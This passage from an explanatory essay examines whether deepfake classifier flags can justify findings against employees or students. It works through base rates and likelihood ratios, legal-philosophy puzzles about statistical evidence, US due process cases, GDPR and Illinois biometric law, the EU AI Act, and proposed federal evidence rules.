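2. "More likely than not" means a probability above 50%.
3. The predictive value is the probability that this recording is fake.
4. The predictive value is above 50%.
5. The company can therefore find that the recording is fake.

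The third premise holds only if the office knows nothing that sets this file apart from the other flagged ones. Suppose the stronger classifier flags 2% of all genuine recordings but 15% of those that have been through a noise-reduction app. A flag on such a recording then has a likelihood ratio of 0.90 / 0.15 = 6 instead of 45. If 30% of disputed files are fake, the hotel cleaner's flagged recording is 72% likely to be fake, down from 95%. If 10% are fake, it is 40% likely to be fake.

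The fourth premise depends on a base rate that nobody has measured for workplaces. If 30% of disputed files are fake, a file flagged by the weaker classifier has a 63% chance of being fake, but if 15% are, the chance is only 41%. An office can't honestly say that it has met the standard if a plausible change in its guess at the base rate would reverse that conclusion.

Even if both premises hold, the conclusion is only about the file, so the company would need more evidence to find that the cleaner forged it. Philosophers of law have focused on the second premise because it seems to permit findings that most people would consider unjust.

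### Gatecrashers and blue buses

L. Jonathan Cohen, a British philosopher, described the gatecrasher case in 1977. A thousand people watch a rodeo, but only 499 of them paid. The organisers issued no tickets, so they can't tell who paid. They sue one spectator, and the only evidence against him is that 501 of the 1,000 didn't pay. There is a 50.1% chance that he is a gatecrasher, so he is more likely than not to be one. If the organisers can win against him on that evidence, they can win against everyone there, including the 499 who paid.

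The blue bus case is based on Smith v. Rapid Transit, a 1945 Massachusetts decision. In the usual version, a bus runs a driver off the road at night, and she knows only that it was a bus. One company operates 80% of the buses in town. Most people think she should not win a suit against that company on this figure alone, although they would accept testimony from a witness who identifies a company's buses correctly 80% of the time.

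Disputed recordings raise the same problem even before anyone runs a classifier. If 30% of them are fake, each person depicted more likely than not did what the recording shows. A school that accepted this reasoning could discipline the 100 people in 100 disputed recordings without watching any of them, and 30 of those people would be innocent.

The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson argued that the missing element is a causal connection between the evidence and the particular event. The company's share of the town's buses would be the same whichever bus hit the driver, but a witness reports a colour because she saw it. A classifier's flag is like the witness's report, because the score depends on the contents of the particular file, while the base rate is like the market share. A predictive value combines the flag with the base rate, and the likelihood ratio measures how much the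 file contributed. The stronger classifier multiplies the odds by 45, so at a base rate of 30% nearly all the support for a finding comes from the file. A flag from a classifier with a ratio of 1.4, like the forensic tool InVID & WeVerify in the tests by Rettinger and colleagues, adds very little support.

But a flag can have the wrong cause. It may come from a headset that strips out breathing, and the office can't tell this from the score. In 2012, David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher proposed a test that deals with this better, which asks whether one would still have believed the claim if it had been false. Someone who blames a bus company because of its market share would have blamed it even if another company's bus had hit the driver. A good classifier would not flag most genuine recordings, so a flag generally passes the test. It fails for an employee whose equipment sets off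 the software on most calls, because the flag would have appeared anyway.

If a bus company has to pay for every accident involving an unidentified bus, driving carefully saves it nothing in those cases. Similarly, an employee who gets flagged whether or not he forges anything has less reason to be honest.

In 1979 the evidence scholar David Kaye offered a more practical explanation, that bare statistics make people wonder why there is no other evidence. If a plaintiff could have found a witness or a timetable but brings only a percentage, the court has a reason to doubt the claim. There is a similar reason to doubt HR if it accuses the cleaner without asking for the original recording on her phone.

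### What refusing statistics costs

Those who would accept the statistics can point out that the driver's claim against the larger bus company is right 80% of the time, so a court that always rejects such claims will be wrong in four cases out of five. The people it wrongly turns away are harmed too. They can also point out that all evidence is uncertain. Witnesses misidentify strangers, and courts accept DNA matches whose strength is statistical.

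The same reply applies to classifiers. Suppose a school resolves the 100 disputed recordings, 30 of them fake, and its only evidence is the software's flags. If it treats every recording as genuine, it makes 30 mistakes. If it follows the stronger classifier, it makes about 4.4 (3 missed fakes and 1.4 false flags), and if it follows the weaker one, it makes 22.5. Refusing to use the stronger classifier would therefore cause about 26 more wrong outcomes per 100 recordings, mostly for people depicted in fakes.

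This is a good argument against ignoring flags, but it supports findings on flags alone only if the school has no way to get more evidence and considers both errors equally bad. Under the rule described earlier for weighing errors, a 50% standard is appropriate if a false accusation is as bad as a missed fake, and a 75% standard if it is three times as bad. The two policies also spread their mistakes differently. If the classifier's false flags cluster on people with the same equipment or accent, those people bear much more than their share of the mistakes even when the total is low.

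Schools and employers can usually obtain more evidence, so they lose little by declining to decide on a flag alone. Cases like the cleaner's are difficult because the search may find nothing. The uncertainty will then harm someone, but a finding that the recording remains unresolved at least avoids condemning either person because of a classifier score.

An investigator can conclude that neither accusation is proven, because each has to be established separately. HR can punish the cleaner only if it establishes that she forged the recording, and the manager only if it establishes that he made the remarks. If the company requires clear and convincing evidence, a 60% chance that the recording is genuine isn't enough to establish either.

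### Treating a person as a member of a group

Some people object to using base rates because they think a worker should be judged on his own conduct. They say it is unfair to hold other people's forgeries against him or to clear him because others are honest.

An office that takes a vendor's score at face value implicitly assumes the base rate in the vendor's calibration set. In the earlier example, using the base rate for screened files instead lowered the score from 98% to about 20%. In screening, this correction mainly protects the accused.

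The objection is stronger when people disagree about which group's base rate to use. Suppose one in 50 remote applicants is an impostor, but only one in 1,000 of those whose previous employer has confirmed their identity by phone. If a flag has a likelihood ratio of 45, a flagged applicant with that confirmation is 48% likely to be an impostor using the first rate and 4% using the second. The narrower group is better if its data are reliable, because it takes the confirmation into account. Offices rarely have such data, so they have reason to calculate the result for several groups and distrust any conclusion that changes between them.

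Some groups should not be used to set a base rate, even if the figures are accurate. News about North Korean workers taking remote jobs could lead a recruiter to find a flag on a Korean applicant more convincing than one on anyone else. That would use national origin as evidence against an individual, which US and European discrimination law generally forbids. It is safer to define groups by the file and the process, such as how the recording reached the office and whether someone disputed it.

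### Notice and a hearing in American public schools

In Goss v. Lopez (1975), the US Supreme Court considered a case in which Ohio public schools had suspended students for up to ten days without a hearing. It held, five to four, that constitutional due process requires a school to tell a student what the accusation is. If the student denies it, the school must explain its evidence and let the student give their side. This normally has to happen before the student leaves, but a school may remove a dangerous student at once and hold the hearing soon afterwards.

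For a short suspension, Goss doesn't require a school to let the student have a lawyer or question witnesses, or to meet any particular standard of proof. The court said that longer suspensions and expulsions may require more formal procedures. The ruling doesn't bind private schools, where students' rights depend mostly on contracts and state law.

A school that tells a student "the software says your video is fake" has arguably explained its evidence, but the student can't usefully respond to that. To support a demand for more than that, the student could cite Mathews v. Eldridge (1976), in which the Supreme Court weighed the person's interest, the risk of a wrong decision and the value of extra safeguards against the government's interest, including cost. If most of a school's flags are wrong, the risk of a wrong decision is high, and asking for the original file costs almost nothing.

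The federal sexual harassment regulations give students more protection in the cases they cover. Both sides can inspect the evidence directly related to the allegations and have at least ten days to respond before the investigator finishes the report. The school must also presume that the accused student is not responsible until the process ends.

### European data protection and biometric privacy

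Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives online recruiting without human intervention as an example. The right has exceptions for contracts, national laws and explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. The UK relaxed its version in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 but kept similar safeguards.

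An employer cannot always avoid the EU's rules on automated decisions by saying that its interviewer decides. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a contract. An interviewer who ends the call whenever the panel shows "Manipulated" is drawing strongly on the result, though no court seems to have applied the ruling to a deepfake classifier. The GDPR also lets an applicant who suspects a flag ask for a copy of the personal data that the employer holds on him, which should include any score linked to his name.

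Whether biometric law applies depends on what the software extracts. Illinois requires a private company to give written notice and get a written release before it collects a voiceprint or a scan of someone's face geometry, and individuals can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The law clearly covers a product that compares a caller's voice with a stored sample of the employee's. It may not cover a classifier that looks only for generation artefacts, particularly if nobody could use its measurements to identify a person. Illinois also requires notice and consent before an employer uses AI to analyse video interviews it asked applicants to record. Scanning people secretly is difficult to reconcile with the purpose of either law.

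### Whether a classifier is high-risk under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on systems used for purposes it lists as high-risk. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed those duties for uses such as employment and education from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

Whether a deepfake classifier is on the list depends on its purpose. The employment category covers recruitment, including software that filters applications or evaluates candidates. A detector sold for job interviews plausibly fits, although a vendor could argue that it checks security and doesn't evaluate candidates. The category also covers software intended for dismissal decisions or for monitoring staff behaviour, so a tool sold for screening employees' evidence would probably fit too.

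The education category includes systems that detect prohibited behaviour by students during tests. It would cover software that checks for an impostor in an online exam, but apparently not the same software checking a video of a playground fight. The closest match for that second use, a system for assessing the reliability of evidence, is in the law enforcement category.

Adding a human reviewer does not by itself take a system off the list. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that human involvement doesn't change what a system is for. A vendor may claim an exemption if its system performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and doesn't profile people. But the Commission would assess connected components together if their joint output materially influences a decision about an individual. Angene (2026),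 in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, draws the same lesson for employers. Reality Defender says of its web application that judgment stays with the customer's analyst, but that statement would not be enough to exempt a product intended for a listed use. The guidelines aren't binding, and the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded expected the final version by the end of 2026.

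Once the duties apply, a vendor will have to state its system's accuracy in the instructions. An employer will have to assign competent people to oversee the system and tell people when it is used to help make decisions about them. Anyone significantly affected by a decision will be able to ask the employer to explain the system's role in it. Until December 2027, people can rely more on data protection law.

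### The proposed American evidence rules

The Federal Rules of Evidence apply to disputes in US federal court, but they don't bind a school office or an HR department. In May 2026, the committee that revises the rules reported on two drafts that would affect classifiers (Furman, 2026, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*).

Draft Rule 707 would apply when a party offers AI output without an expert, and the output would count as expert opinion if a person gave it. A flag presented by an HR officer who only ran the program is a clear example. The party would have to show, ordinarily through an expert, that the output is based on sufficient data and a reliable method, reliably applied to the case. Under the draft note, judges would also consider whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar to the case, whether independent evaluators have tested it, and whether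 the other side knows enough about how it works.

Few products described earlier would pass that test, because hardly any independent trials used recordings like those that reach a school. Under the note, convincing validation studies with "a low rate of error" may substitute for an expert, but the note doesn't specify which error rate. A judge who learned only that a program flags 2% of genuine recordings might consider that low, even though 82% of its flags could be wrong when it is used for screening.

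Draft Rule 901(c) concerns suspected deepfakes. To introduce a recording, a party now needs only enough evidence to support a finding that the recording is what the party says it is, and a witness's testimony usually suffices. Under the draft, an opponent who alleges a deepfake would first have to present evidence from which a reasonable person could find fabrication. If the opponent does so, the party offering the recording would have to persuade the judge that it is more likely than not authentic.

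The draft doesn't explain whether a classifier's flag would satisfy the first step, and the answer could depend on the base rate. If 2% of recordings like the cleaner's are fake, a flag with a likelihood ratio of 45 makes hers 48% likely to be fake, just below what a finding requires. If 5% are fake, the probability rises to 70%. A judge who overlooked a 2% base rate could send her to the second step on a flag that is more likely wrong than right. The draft note says that testimony from a witness with knowledge will not ordinarily be enough at that step, and she may have little other evidence.

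Brinsa (2026), in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, reports that the committee's adviser, Daniel Capra, has proposed listing eight facts that could support a challenge. They include compression artefacts, a missing original file, known use of generative AI tools by the person offering the recording, and independent evidence that contradicts it. The list sensibly leaves out classifier results. But the cleaner's genuine recording could still match several items if she lost the original and her noise-reduction app used generative AI.

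Neither draft is close to becoming law. The committee has seen few deepfake disputes so far. Brinsa reports that only 15 of the 931 federal judges who answered a January 2026 survey said a litigant had challenged a recording or photograph as a deepfake. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that Rule 707 could not take effect for more than three years. The committee heard from experts in October, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as moving towards shelving the project.

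Waiting is risky because the existing rules assume that judges and jurors can recognise a fake. In a forthcoming article summarised by Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026), three legal scholars call this an unstated premise. The experiments on human reviewers described earlier give good reason to doubt that assumption.

### How courts have treated detectors and claims of fakery

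No reported decision seems to depend on a deepfake classifier's score. The nearest American example, Harris v. Adams (2024), involves an AI-text detector. The parents of a student at Hingham High School in Massachusetts asked a federal court to order the school to change his grade and record after it disciplined him for using AI in a history project. Turnitin had flagged the work. The teacher then found that the student had spent about 52 minutes in the document, while most classmates had spent seven to nine hours, and that some of the books he cited did not exist.

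The court refused the order and noted that the school had not relied on the detection software alone. The flag prompted the inquiry, but the proof came from the document's history and false citations. The decision doesn't show how a court would rule if a flag were the only evidence. It also came at a preliminary stage, when the parents had to show that they were likely to win.

Judges have ruled on alleged deepfakes by means other than classifiers. In September 2025, California judge Victoria Kolakowski dismissed Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield after concluding, from metadata and visible oddities in the footage, that the plaintiffs had submitted deepfake video as testimony. Lee (2026) reports in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* that an Ontario court rejected unsupported claims of manipulated police body-camera footage in R. v. Medow (2025). Lee writes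 that the Canadian Judicial Council tells judges neither to accept such a claim just because deepfakes exist nor to dismiss it without considering it, but to decide it on the rest of the evidence.

Fabricated evidence can lead to criminal charges without being tested. Brinsa describes a federal indictment in Texas based on fabricated audiovisual material from a confidential informant. Prosecutors later dropped the case, and the fabrication became public only when a court sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. Nobody has established that he used AI. A classifier might have caught the fabrication, but the public record doesn't suggest that a forensic examination did.

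### What an accused person needs to contest a flag

An accused person needs the name and version of the tool, because its error rates can change with each update. The office should also disclose every tool it ran and every result, so that nobody can cite one flag and leave out the other results.

The score and threshold matter because the word "flagged" alone doesn't show how strong the evidence is. With the threshold of 70 from the earlier example, scores of 72 and 95 would both count as flags, although the evidence from the second is about ten times as strong.

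The false positive rate on genuine recordings that resemble the disputed one is much more useful than the vendor's general rate, and an accused person can sometimes supply a rough estimate of it. The cleaner could make ten new recordings with the same phone, pocket and noise-reduction app, and ask HR to run them through the same version of the classifier. If it flagged four of them, its false positive rate on her recordings would be about 40%. With a detection rate of 90%, the likelihood ratio would then be 2.25, and a flag would raise a 30% chance of forgery only to 49%. Ten recordings are too few to estimate the rate precisely, but four false flags would be very unlikely if the true rate were 2%.

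Romero-Moreno's *Deepfake detection in generative AI* recommends legal support for explainable AI, which is meant to show why a classifier gave a recording its score. A map of the pixels that raised the score could help an accused person show that the classifier reacted to a phone filter. The map would not show how often the classifier reacts that way to genuine recordings, so it can't replace the error rate.

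The accused also needs the exact file that the office tested, to compare it with the original. The employer or school often controls both the file and the records of how it moved through its systems. Brinsa argues that as detection gets harder, courts will rely on a recording's history, and whoever holds that history will have the advantage. If HR suspends an employee and locks her out of her email the same morning, she may lose the message that proves when she sent the recording. HR should preserve this evidence and give her a copy before asking her to answer the accusation.
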